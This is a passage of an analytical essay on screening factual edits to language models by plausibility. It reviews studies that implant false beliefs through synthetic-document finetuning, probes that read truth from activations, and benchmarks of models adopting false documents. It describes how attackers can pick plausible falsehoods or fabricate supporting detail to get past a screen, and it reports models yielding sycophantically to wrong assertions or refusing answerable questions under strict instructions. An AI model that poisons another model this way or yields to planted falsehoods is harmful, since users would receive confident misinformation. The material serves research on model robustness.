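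The screen blocks 60 falsehoods but also rejects 90 truths, so it breaks even when accepting a falsehood does 1.5 times as much harm as losing a truth. The screen is worth having if a falsehood does twice as much harm, but if the two errors do equal harm, the developer would be better off accepting every edit.

### An attacker who chooses plausible falsehoods

The screen blocks 60 falsehoods out of 100 when the people proposing them don't take it into account. An attacker who knows about it can propose falsehoods that sound ordinary, such as the claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS. If the model's weights are public, the attacker can compute the plausibility scores directly. Otherwise, they can submit edits and see which ones change the model's answers.

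Suppose that as a result only 5 of the 100 falsehoods now fall below the cut-off. The screen still refuses 90 truths, so its benefit matches its harm only if accepting a falsehood is 18 times as harmful as refusing a truth. People reporting true events can't adapt in the same way, because they can reword a report but can't swap the event for a more plausible one.

The screen now refuses 10% of truths and only 5% of falsehoods, so a refusal is mild evidence that a claim is true. Of the 95 refused edits, 90 (about 95%) are true, compared with 90% of all proposed edits.

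This is too pessimistic about attackers who need the model to believe one particular claim. Someone who wants a model to deny a well-documented massacre gains little from making it misstate the date of a trade agreement. The screen may stop the denial, or force the attacker to settle for something less useful. Counting blocked attempts misses that benefit, because an attacker who knows an attempt will fail may never make it. But an attacker who only wants to make the model less accurate, or who has many possible targets, loses very little by switching to plausible claims.

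### What a surprising truth is worth

The count so far treats all lost truths as equal, but a plausibility screen refuses the truths that would have taught the model most. Information theory measures how much someone learns from a true claim as the negative logarithm of its prior probability, in bits if the logarithm is base 2. The result of a fair coin toss gives 1 bit, and a true claim with a prior of 1 in 1,000 gives about 10. The screen accepts a true claim that the model already thought 99% likely, but that claim gives only about a hundredth of a bit.

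Absurd falsehoods are further from what the model believes than plausible ones, but blocking them doesn't save correspondingly more. Suppose that accepting an edit raises the model's probability for the claim to 99%, and that the model's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives to the claim or its negation, whichever is true.

| Prior probability of the claim | Gain from accepting it if true | Loss from accepting it if false |
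|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 bits | 6.1 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 6.6 bits |

The model gains nearly six times as much from accepting the surprising truth as from accepting the unsurprising one. But the absurd falsehood does barely more damage than the plausible one, because the model ends up confidently wrong either way.

If every refused claim in the original stream had a prior of 1 in 1,000, refusing the 90 truths would lose about 896 bits of learning, and blocking the 60 falsehoods would prevent about 399 bits of damage. The break-even ratio would rise from 1.5 to about 2.2, so the screen would be worthwhile only if a bit of damage mattered at least 2.2 times as much as a bit of missed learning.

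Weighting the count by bits is only a rough correction, because bits measure surprise rather than usefulness. The winning number in a foreign lottery carries many bits, but few people will ask for it. The weighting does suit some important cases, such as when regulators withdraw a drug that doctors have trusted for years. The news is surprising because so much of the training text recommends the drug, and a model that misses the news will keep recommending it.

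### When a falsehood costs much more

Some falsehoods could do far more harm than a missed update. *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* (Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2023) cites recent events as evidence that misinformation can seriously harm individuals and societies, including through people's health behaviour. A false drug dose in a model that millions of people consult could kill someone, while most missed updates only leave users with an outdated answer. If accepting a falsehood does 100 times as much harm as losing a truth, the screen in the example prevents more harm than it causes, even after attackers have adapted.

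Whether a Bayesian would accept an edit also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If accepting a false claim does harm F and refusing a true one does harm T, the developer should accept the edit only when the posterior odds that the claim is true are higher than F/T. The claim that started at 1 in 1,000 ended at odds of about 10 to 1, which makes it 91% likely to be true. If accepting a falsehood on that subject would do 50 times as much harm as missing a truth, the developer should still refuse the claim, because the odds would have to be higher than 50 to 1.

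This is a good argument for caution about dangerous subjects but a weaker one for a plausibility screen, because an edit's implausibility is often a poor guide to the harm it could do. An edit that doubles the dose of a common medicine can look plausible, while the claim that the moon is made of cheese is implausible but would hurt almost nobody. A developer worried about harm could require stronger evidence for edits about medicines or weapons than for edits about football managers.

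The other advantage of a screen is that someone can review its refusals. If the developer sends the 150 refused edits in the original stream to a reliable reviewer, that person will restore the 90 truths and confirm the 60 falsehoods. The remaining drawbacks are the delay and the reviewer's time. Reviewing refusals is also a more efficient way to find falsehoods than checking edits at random, because 150 randomly chosen edits would contain only about 15.

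The advantage disappears once attackers adapt. The 95 refused edits then contain 5 falsehoods, fewer than the 9 or 10 expected in 95 edits picked at random. The reviewer can still recover the lost truths.

### How common falsehood is

All of these totals depend on the share of proposed edits that are false. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) studied a similar trade-off in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, asking whether it does more good to reduce belief in misinformation or to increase belief in reliable news. They simulated 1,000 people who see different amounts of news, 5% of it misinformation, and who on average accept 60% of the reliable items and 30% of the misinformation. Their information score is the number of reliable items accepted minus the number of misinformation items accepted, divided by the total number of items.

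In the simulations, stopping all acceptance of misinformation raised the score by about as much as raising acceptance of reliable news from 60% to 61%. The stated averages imply a slightly larger equivalent rise of about 1.6 percentage points, which is still small. By this score, a filter that blocked all misinformation would do more harm than good if it also lowered acceptance of reliable news by two percentage points.

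The result follows almost entirely from the low base rate of misinformation. If a fraction f of the news is misinformation and people accept 30% of it, the break-even change in acceptance of reliable news is 0.3 × f / (1 − f). This is 0.3 percentage points when 1% of news is misinformation, 3.3 points at 10%, and 30 points at 50%, where fighting misinformation would look like a much better use of effort.

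The evidence for the 5% figure is fairly good for what it covers. Studies in the United States put misinformation at between 0.7% and 6% of people's online news, and the estimates for France, Germany and Britain are no higher. But most of these studies classify whole outlets rather than individual stories, and they leave out group chats and people's own posts. Acerbi and colleagues also say the share may be higher in the global south.

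The acceptance rates are less certain. *Estimation of the acceptance rate of fake news and reliable information* (2022), an appendix to the paper, traces the 60% and 30% mainly to experiments that used hand-picked and sometimes old headlines. One study avoided this by having people rate popular new stories within 72 hours, and found acceptance rates of 57% for true news and 37% for false. The conclusion doesn't depend much on these numbers. Even when the simulated people accepted 90% of misinformation, eliminating all of it helped only as much as a four-point rise in acceptance of reliable news.

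Acerbi and colleagues' model gives an accepted falsehood the same weight as an accepted truth and leaves out the possibility that a few falsehoods are extraordinarily damaging. They think this omission is unlikely to matter. They cite evidence that most misinformation has little effect, and argue that a reliable report could counter each falsehood, so the more harmful the falsehood, the more valuable the correction. This is less reassuring for a language model that screens out implausible edits, because it might accept the falsehood and then refuse the correction.

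Applying the same reasoning to edits gives the following break-even ratios, assuming that the screen always refuses 10% of true edits.

| Share of proposed edits that are false | Break-even ratio if the screen blocks 60% of falsehoods | Break-even ratio if it blocks 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17 | 2 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 18 |
| 5% | 3.2 | 38 |
| 1% | 16.5 | 198 |

The rate of falsehood among edits may differ from the rate in a news diet, and it could vary widely between the routes by which edits reach a model. A form that lets anyone on the internet propose a change might attract mostly spam and mischief, and screening those edits could do more good than harm even if each falsehood did less harm than a lost truth. Edits that a developer's own staff send through a signed channel nobody else can use might be 99% true, but a score based on the prior ignores the channel as evidence.

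## Experiments that implant facts in a model's weights

Researchers can measure how strongly a language model resists a falsehood by training the model on it and checking whether the model comes to believe it. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They did not screen the edits first, so any resistance came from the model itself. They were trying to overcome that resistance because false beliefs are useful in safety research. For instance, a tester may want a model to believe that nobody is testing it.

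### Four grades of falsehood

The claims fell into four grades, according to how much the model's existing knowledge stood in the way.

| Grade | Claims | Example | What the model had learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Western intelligence faked the Berlin Wall, and the physical wall dates from late 1989 | Basic knowledge contradicts it |
| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four | It sounds plausible, but specialist knowledge contradicts it |
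| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters narrowly removed abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022 | The training text reports the opposite result |
| After the cutoff | 5 | Donald Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days, and it never took effect | Nothing in the training text contradicts it |

Each claim came with a story several paragraphs long about a world in which it was true. The story for the claim that traders unconsciously favour prices based on Fibonacci numbers, for example, included an invented discoverer, brain mechanism and analysis of 14 million trades. Anyone who wanted to get a falsehood past a screen could fabricate supporting detail just as easily.

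Slocum and colleagues tried all three editing methods on these stories. For the system prompt, they had Claude write 20 versions, each as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best. AlphaEdit, which changes the weights directly, handles only simple facts, so they first broke each story into single sentences. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and put a marker at the top of each generated document. Without the web pages and the marker, the model tended to bring up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations.

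### Which falsehoods held

A model can repeat a claim without using it, so Slocum and colleagues first tested models on tasks that depended on the implanted claim but didn't mention it. After implanting the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. A second model judged whether each answer matched the false claim or the truth. Prompting and document finetuning both led the model to use the implanted claims in these tasks, but they worked less well for egregious claims in practical tasks such as writing code.

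AlphaEdit mostly failed. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found a similar weakness in direct weight edits with a simpler test. It joined each question to its edited answer and asked the model whether the resulting statement was true. With the same edits, the model was much less accurate on this test than when it only had to complete the sentence.

Three further tests pressured the models to abandon the claims. In one, the model read that someone had just finetuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. In another, it had to find the error in a passage that assumed the claim. In the third, it defended the claim over four turns against a second model arguing the opposite. The prompted models often abandoned the claims. The models finetuned on documents kept most of them, except some of the egregious ones. In the debate about the Kansas amendment, which voters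 had rejected with 59% against, the prompted model eventually conceded that its account was "problematic", while the finetuned model kept explaining how rural turnout had carried the amendment.

More reasoning didn't help either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and told it to think critically. Its agreement with the false claims barely changed with up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. The model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones.

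Some implanted claims passed one test and failed another. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a passage that stated it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a partial replication of earlier work with synthetic documents, argues that language models have a loose collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that a tester could look up. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests that whether a belief holds across contexts probably depends more on its content than on how it got into the model. If that is right, inverse cube gravity is brittle because it conflicts with the rest of the physics the model has learned, and a true claim that conflicted as badly might be brittle too.

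### What the model's resistance responds to

The unedited model's log-probability score for the claim was the best predictor of success. It accounted for around 60% of the variation on most measures and did far better than the model's own plausibility rating. The claims deliberately ranged from absurd to ordinary, and the score might predict less among claims that are closer in plausibility.

A screen based on log-probability would therefore refuse the claims that are hardest to implant through training and admit the ones that training implants most firmly. Because training already has trouble implanting the claims the screen refuses, it would add less protection than its refusal rate suggests.

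Repetition also weakens the model's resistance. Claims usually began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and egregious claims benefited most from additional documents. They also benefited from variety. When Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed but used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, agreement with one egregious claim, about a supposed programming convention, fell from 80% to 50%. By contrast, a screen with a fixed cut-off would produce the same result however many documents the attacker wrote.

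Under Bayes' rule, a model should give more weight to reliable sources. To test whether training produces this behavior, the researchers rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous and credible, invented but believable, or missing. None of these changes made much difference to how strongly the model believed the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the beliefs somewhat, but it also made the documents vaguer. With so many documents in agreement, the model may already have believed the claims nearly as strongly as it could, so a source's authority might still matter when evidence is scarce or sources disagree.

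Adding warnings to the documents did little to stop the model from learning the false claims. One version opened with a statement that the text was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. Another also listed exactly which parts were false. Both weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the others. The model could recognize the warnings when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, but the training process made almost no use of that ability. This is the study's best argument for a separate check before training.

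On events after its training cutoff, the unedited model often sided with the false version, in which the surprising event never happened. It also declined to answer about half the time, saying that the event was too recent. After finetuning, the model declined 20% of the time. The published scores exclude these refusals. High scores in this grade are therefore weak evidence of how well the editing worked, but they do show a model preferring plausible falsehoods to surprising truths when it has no evidence either way.

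### Reading truth from inside the model

A screen could use a truth probe instead of a sentence's probability. A truth probe is a simple classifier trained to distinguish true statements from false ones from a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. If the probe tracked truth and not just familiarity, the screen might accept surprising truths.

*What happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the probe's readings for three falsehoods before and after document finetuning. The models were small versions of Llama 3, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. A reading near 1 means the probe classifies the claim as true.

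| False claim | 3B, before | 3B, after | 8B, before | 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| The results of mathematics depend on location | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

In the smaller model, the dwarf-planet claim scored as high as a set of plainly true statements, which averaged 0.94 before any training. A screen that used these probes with a cut-off of 0.5 would have accepted that claim in both models, and the claim that mathematics depends on location in one. The test covered only three claims, and larger models may represent truth more clearly. Even so, the dwarf-planet claim is the sort of ordinary-sounding falsehood that a plausibility score would also miss.

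The proposed document may also change a probe's result if it is in the model's context. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on general knowledge and applied them to the 70B model. A persuasive system prompt, with no change to the weights, made the probes classify most of the false claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A screen could avoid this by probing the model on the claim alone, but it would then not take the document's evidence into account.

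They also built a much stricter test. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the 8B version of Llama 3.1, and added 20 subjects they hadn't trained it on. They then trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each subject. They included the implanted truths so that the probe couldn't succeed merely by detecting that a claim came from synthetic documents. The probe identified most of the falsehoods but missed every post-cutoff one and three of the five plausible pre-cutoff ones.

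These probes were trained on examples labelled by people who knew the answers, which no real screen would have, yet they still failed on the most plausible claims. How much this matters depends on whether a screen is used before or after the edit. Before the edit, the model still encodes how Kansas voted, so a probe has something to detect. After the edit, that information may no longer be detectable, which makes a probe a poor tool for finding falsehoods the model has already absorbed. For events after the training cutoff, the model has no record of the outcome at either stage, so its internal state cannot reveal what happened.

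The probe missed three of five plausible pre-cutoff claims, a sample so small that the true miss rate could be anywhere between about 15% and 95%. The paper's list of claims also describes three of the five post-cutoff events much as they really happened, including the attack on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025. This may be a mistake in the list, but if the training documents said the same, the probe correctly passed those three. A nonlinear classifier might find a difference that a linear one can't.

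Slocum and colleagues analyzed the components of a similar probe and found that it had partly learned to favor what is normal. Some components responded to statistically typical cases or cautious choices and counted towards "true". One of these also responded to majority social traits, such as being cisgender. Other components responded to hypothetical scenarios and counted towards "false". The likely cause is that the synthetic documents used words like "unexpected" far more often than ordinary web pages do. A screen built on such a probe would penalize a true claim for being unusual, which is the problem the screen was meant to fix.

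Edits that a model accepts may also make the probe worse at separating true statements from false ones. In the LessWrong tests, the gap between the probe's average readings for plainly true and plainly false statements shrank by about 0.15 in the 8B model after training on falsehoods. Training on ordinary dialogue did not change the gap, but training on mathematics problems that contained nothing false shrank it by 0.13. The change of subject could therefore explain much of the shrinkage seen after training on falsehoods.

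### Newer and larger models

Slocum and colleagues found no sign that more capable models resist falsehoods better. When they implanted six claims in models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models took up the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones, possibly because they generalize better from the same amount of training. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tried, took up the claims very strongly.

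Results from 2026 are more mixed. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes using the method at Apollo Research, a safety lab, mainly on OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The models could recall an implanted fact when asked directly, but often failed to act on it in a task where it mattered. Højmark and Scheurer got better results by removing the document marker and the web pages that Slocum's group had added, and by writing documents closer to the task. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* similarly reports that training on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's answers to direct questions but not its behaviour on later tasks. This kind of failure would harm true edits just as much, since a model could correctly answer every question about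 a drug's withdrawal and still recommend the drug.

In the newest follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt, so that researchers wouldn't have to train a new model for each claim. They generated 10,280 false claims in the same four grades and trained models on documents about thousands of them, each document preceded by its claim in the tag. For comparison, they also finetuned a separate model on each of 25 claims. In every grade, these single-claim models stuck to the false claim more reliably when questions assumed the real facts.

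The tag method worked least well on egregious and post-cutoff claims. The post-cutoff result looks like the reverse of the earlier one, but it has a different cause. The model had no stored information about these events, so it cited the prompt as its source instead of stating the claim without attribution. Size had a similar effect. After training on 4,000 claims, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 used a new claim without citing the prompt about 76% of the time on simple questions. A newer Qwen model with 27 billion parameters answered in line with the claims about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its answers did so without citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger count a citation as a failure because they want the model to treat the claim as its own knowledge. For someone worried about false edits, a citation is close to ideal, because the user gets the new claim along with a warning about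 its source.

They also looked for signs of disbelief inside the models by translating middle-layer activations into words and counting terms such as "false" and "mistaken". In the unedited Qwen3-8B, these terms appeared much more often when the prompt contained a false claim than when it did not. After a model was finetuned on a claim, the terms no longer appeared in response to that claim, though they still did for other falsehoods. This supports measuring any such signal before the edit. The signal's meaning is less clear, because a surprising truth also conflicts with the model's knowledge and might produce the same terms.

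Further training can erase an edit that initially worked. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that direct weight edits tended to survive it when the new answer was a common word, such as "English" or "piano", and tended to disappear when the answer was rare, such as the name of an order of lichens. This observation comes from reading through examples rather than from a controlled comparison. If it holds up, a true edit about an obscure subject could pass a screen and still be lost the next time the developer trains the model.

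### The missing experiment

These experiments don't measure how often a model refuses true claims. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true facts, but only as controls for the probe. Their main tests used only falsehoods, so a claim that failed to take hold counted as a failed edit, and the results don't show whether an equally plausible true claim would have taken hold any better. The resistance they measured is also a matter of degree, whereas a screen makes a single decision to accept or reject an edit.

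An experiment to settle this would need pairs of true and false claims to which the unedited model assigns equal probability. The false claim has to be a separate claim rather than the true one's denial, because a model that assigns 5% to the fall of the Assad regime assigns 95% to its survival. A suitable partner would be the fall of another government that in fact survived, if the model also assigns that 5%. All the claims should concern events after the model's training cutoff, so that it can't have memorized the answers, and the claims in each pair should match in length, subject and word rarity, which also affect log-probability.

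The 10,280 false claims from Sutradhar and Roger are useful raw material because each has a true counterpart. But the true counterpart of an absurd claim is usually common knowledge. For example, one of the false claims is that light travels more slowly than sound, and its correction would surprise no one. Researchers would have to gather surprising truths separately, from news and from overturned scientific findings.

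If a screen refuses claims by the same plausibility score that the experimenter used to match them, it will refuse true and false ones at equal rates, however good it is. The matched set can only show whether something other than plausibility distinguishes the two, such as a probe, the model's judgment of the evidence or its resistance during training. There is some reason to hope that they can be distinguished. A comment on *Negation Neglect*, a forum post about models that fail to learn negations from their training text, points out that models firmly believe many real events that would have seemed implausible beforehand. Unlike an invented event, which has only the documents written to support it, a real event leaves traces in thousands of texts written for other purposes.

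The experimenter could separate that advantage from the style of the writing by training on each true claim twice, once with generated documents like those for the false claims and once with genuine news coverage. If the genuine coverage implanted surprising truths much better, much of the apparent resistance to truth would be due to poor evidence.

Estimating how many truths a screen would refuse is a separate task that requires edits in the proportions in which they actually arrive. The researcher could collect every correction a developer made over several months, along with falsehoods from people trying to get past the screen, and count how many of each kind would be refused at every possible cut-off. This requires only scoring the edits, without any training, so it would take little compute on any model that exposes its probabilities.

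The matched part would cost more. Distinguishing a 10% refusal rate from a 20% one takes about 200 claims in each group. Slocum and colleagues put the cost of generating documents at $16 to $80 per claim, depending on the model that wrote them, so 400 claims would cost $6,400 to $32,000 before any training.

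## Experiments that set documents against a model's beliefs

Researchers who implant facts in a model's weights have mostly implanted false ones, so it is unclear how often a model would reject true ones. Putting the claim in a document makes it easier to test for both false acceptance and false rejection. The experimenter asks a model a question, records its answer, and asks again with a document that contradicts the answer. The model makes a false acceptance if it abandons a correct answer for the document's false claim, and a false rejection if it keeps its answer when the document is right.

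These tests don't change the model's weights, so the model may accept a claim in one conversation without carrying it into the next, and training might still instill a claim it rejects here. But they test the same beliefs that a screen for implausible edits would rely on. The setting is also common in practice, since many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents and the model reads them before it answers.

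### Two error rates on the same models

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) built *ClashEval*, an early benchmark of this kind, from 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, dates, names and places. They paired each question with an excerpt containing the right answer, then altered that answer by amounts ranging from slight to absurd. They multiplied most numbers by factors between 0.1 and 10 and moved years by up to a century. A person called Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

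| Model | Adopted a false document's answer when its own was right | Kept its own wrong answer when the document was right | Gave some third answer when the document was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 4% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 7% | 7% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 4% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 4% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 6% | 10% |

Every model was far more likely to accept a false document than to keep a wrong answer when the document was correct. The exact rates depend on how the errors are defined. Wu and colleagues' written definitions count any wrong answer, which would include the third answers and raise the rate of lost truths to between 10% and 21%. Their text and summary table also give rates exactly half the size of those above, such as 30.4% instead of 61% for GPT-4o. Dividing by all the conflicts, including those in which the other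 source was right, gives these lower rates.

False rejections were rare partly because of the kind of facts tested. GPT-4o answered only 9% of the news questions correctly without an article and 97% with the right one. But those questions all asked for numbers, such as the points a basketball player scored in a title game. Such figures are improbable but easy to believe, like the lottery results in Price's argument. The fall of a government would be a harder test. The models did worse on drug doses, about which they do have prior beliefs. Given the right excerpt, GPT-4o answered 86% of those questions correctly and Llama 3 only 60%, though some of these errors could come from misreading the excerpt.

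The models accepted a document's answer less often the further it was altered from the truth. For alterations of the same size, Claude Opus accepted the document's answer 30% less often than GPT-4o. A model's acceptance rate also fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject, for every 10-point rise in the probability it assigned to its own answer.

This kind of resistance can block absurd errors without blocking plausible ones, as one of the drug questions shows. GPT-4o put the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation at 20 mg, but the right answer was 30 mg. It changed its answer to 30 when the document said 30, and to 45, a plausible overdose, when the document said 45. It stayed at 20 when the document gave an absurd dose of 3, 12 or 300.

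Supplying more documents made both GPT-4o and Claude Opus less likely to adopt false answers, but it also made Claude Opus less likely to adopt right ones. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each question, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 38% of the time, compared with 58% in a matched run. For Claude Opus, that rate fell only from 29% to 24%, while the rate of adopting the right answer fell from 90% to 78%.

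### A correction that works like a screen

Wu and colleagues also tried a simple fix. They generated one answer with the document and one without it, then compared the average probability the model gave to the tokens of each. If the answer generated without the document had the higher average, they discarded the other one. This is close to a credibility limit, except that the model scores the document-based answer after the document has been added to its context, not before.

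A model is very confident when it repeats what it has just read in a document, so this comparison favours the document. A second version compared percentiles instead. For example, an answer from memory that ranked above 70% of the model's other answers from memory in confidence would beat a document-based answer that ranked above only 40% of other document-based answers. The rates below are double the published ones, to match the earlier table.

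| Model | False acceptance: uncorrected | Raw comparison | Percentiles | False rejection: uncorrected | Raw comparison | Percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 39% | 21% | 4% | 9% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 51% | 22% | 6% | 11% | 29% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 47% | 22% | 4% | 9% | 38% |

The percentile version of the correction cut false acceptance by more than half for every model, but it quadrupled false rejection for GPT-4o and increased it ninefold for Llama 3. It still did better than reverting to the model's own answers at random. With GPT-4o, overall accuracy was 75.4% with the correction and 57.5% with random reversion at the same level of false rejection.

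Whether the percentile correction is worthwhile depends on how often the document is wrong. If rejecting a truth and accepting a falsehood do equal harm, the correction breaks even when the document is wrong in about 25% of conflicts for GPT-4o, 37% for GPT-3.5 and 52% for Llama 3. Below those shares, it loses more truths than it blocks falsehoods. Llama 3's accuracy still rose from 50% to 65%, but only because third answers, which match neither the document nor the model's first answer, fell from 21% to 5%. The correction often replaced them with the model's first answer. The combined rate of the other two errors rose slightly.

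Using percentiles also builds in an assumption about how often documents are wrong. Half of all answers of each kind are above their own median by definition, so comparing percentiles tends to favour the model's memory about half the time, even in a library where nearly every document is true.

### No fixed rule suits every supply of documents

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, prove a general version of this point. They give a system 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Suppose a fixed rule averages A points on questions with a right document and B on questions with a wrong one. If a share π of the documents is right, its average score is

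πA + (1 − π)B

A fixed rule's score is a straight line in π. Someone who knew π could choose the rule that scores best at that value, and these best scores form a curve that lies on or above every fixed rule's line. A fixed rule matches the curve only where it is the best choice.

These experiments also show that the size of a disagreement need not indicate whether the model or the document is right. AdaCAD, a method for generating answers, gives a document more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. Its measure of disagreement averaged 0.375 when Llama 3.1 8B had the right answer and the document was wrong, and 0.367 when both were wrong. On questions this model could answer unaided, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer for 70% of the wrong documents, compared with 20% when the same model read them without AdaCAD. A screen that refused documents merely for disagreeing with the model would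 favor the model instead, with no better information about which was right.

Pham and Tran built a system that has the model write down what it knows before it answers, estimates how reliable each note is, and lets the operator state π. On their own benchmark, whose documents are sets of linked facts, it beat or statistically tied the best fixed method at every mix of right and wrong documents. They then tested it on ClashEval, having recorded their hypotheses in advance. With Llama 3.1 8B it scored 11 points higher than ordinary reading, but GenRead, a method that ignores the document altogether, scored almost 20 points higher still. Ignoring the documents helped because 89% of them were false in this test. On the unaltered documents, GenRead trailed by 54 points.

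Checking documents against a model's beliefs can only help if those beliefs are accurate enough, and the system did badly where the model's own answers were often wrong. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, a Qwen model was wrong 60% of the time by itself. The system scored 2.0 with this model, while simply reading the document scored 11.4.

Training a model to resist false claims can also make it less likely to accept corrections. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models on common-sense and mathematics questions. When a model's own answer was wrong, it adopted a correct assertion 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the subject and on whether the assertion came from a user or a document. When its own answer was right and the assertion was wrong, it kept its answer only 31%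 to 41% of the time. They then trained two small models on a mixture of right, wrong and conflicting assertions. After training, Qwen3-8B kept 67% of its right answers when given wrong assertions, up from 18%, but it adopted only 65% of corrections, down from 92%.

Li and colleagues describe the trained models as still very willing to accept corrections, but the share of corrections that Qwen3-8B failed to adopt rose from 8% to 35% after training. Training also raised the model's unaided accuracy from 66% to 75%, so the questions it still got wrong were probably harder, which may partly explain why it adopted fewer corrections.

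### When documents win

Earlier studies disagreed about how often models follow documents that contradict their beliefs. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models ignored a contradicting passage about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues later found that models followed one about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes this gap to the quality of the passages. Longpre's group swapped one name for another, so the rest of the passage still supported the original answer. Xie's group used fluent text written to support the false answer.

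Other disagreements, he argues, come from comparing three different situations:

- The model sees one document and answers. What matters most is how coherent the document is.
- The model has already given its own answer when the document arrives. What matters most is how well it knows the fact.
- The instructions name the source to use, and this can override everything else.

He tested the account on 450 questions about subjects from the obscure to the famous, with five models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each document was a single confident sentence containing a false answer. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98% of the time when shown only the sentence, and 84% of the time when it had first answered the question itself. The second figure ranged from 95% for the least known subjects to 71% for the best known. The prompt used after the model had answered also included a statement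 that a new source disagreed, which may have made the models more cautious, so having committed to an answer might explain only part of the drop.

Instructions had a much larger effect. In a test on 100 of the questions, all five models followed the false sentence every time when told to use only the document. When they were shown the same sentence but told to rely on their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Llama 4 Maverick 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%.

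Every document in this study was false, so the study doesn't measure how often models reject true ones. The models' own answers were also often wrong, from 38% of the time for GPT-5.5 to 60% for DeepSeek V3, so a model that resisted the document sometimes kept a different error. When a prompt reminded Llama 4 Maverick of its earlier answer, it gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, following the false sentence in 83% of cases where its answer had been wrong and 57% where it had been right. The other four models showed no clear difference.

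A strict instruction can also stop a model from using knowledge it has. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that could answer about 84% of a set of questions without documents. When it was told to answer only from the supplied passages and was given true passages on other subjects, it declined to answer in all 147 cases. By contrast, *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that when small open models did answer after reading a misleading passage, 60% of their answers repeated the passage's falsehood and 4% were correct answers from memory.

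A developer who screens edits by asking a model to judge each one would therefore have to word the prompt carefully. The same model could accept nearly every edit when told to rely on the supporting document and refuse most of them when told to rely on its training.

### Updates that were justified at the time

All these error rates measure whether the model ended up with the truth. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose judging an update by the support available when the model made it. Good evidence sometimes points to a falsehood and an unsupported assertion sometimes turns out to be true, and in either case the model has no correct answer to check against.

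By that standard, GPT-4o's 61% is less damning than it looks. A doctor who read in an apparently reliable drug reference that the maximum dose of olanzapine is 45 mg would have reason to believe it. Accepting 300 mg would be harder to justify. A credibility limit does worse because it rejects claims regardless of the evidence, so even its correct refusals may be unjustified.

Shapira and colleagues gave exam questions to Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models, along with support for wrong answers that another model had found plausible. The models followed an expert or reference work more often than a user. The better a source's stated record of accuracy, the more often they followed it.

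Models that resisted users also tended to resist better sources. In a test that mixed right and wrong suggestions, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was also less willing to make warranted changes. System prompts telling models to be wary of users made them less receptive to trustworthy sources as well, though the prompts mentioned only users.

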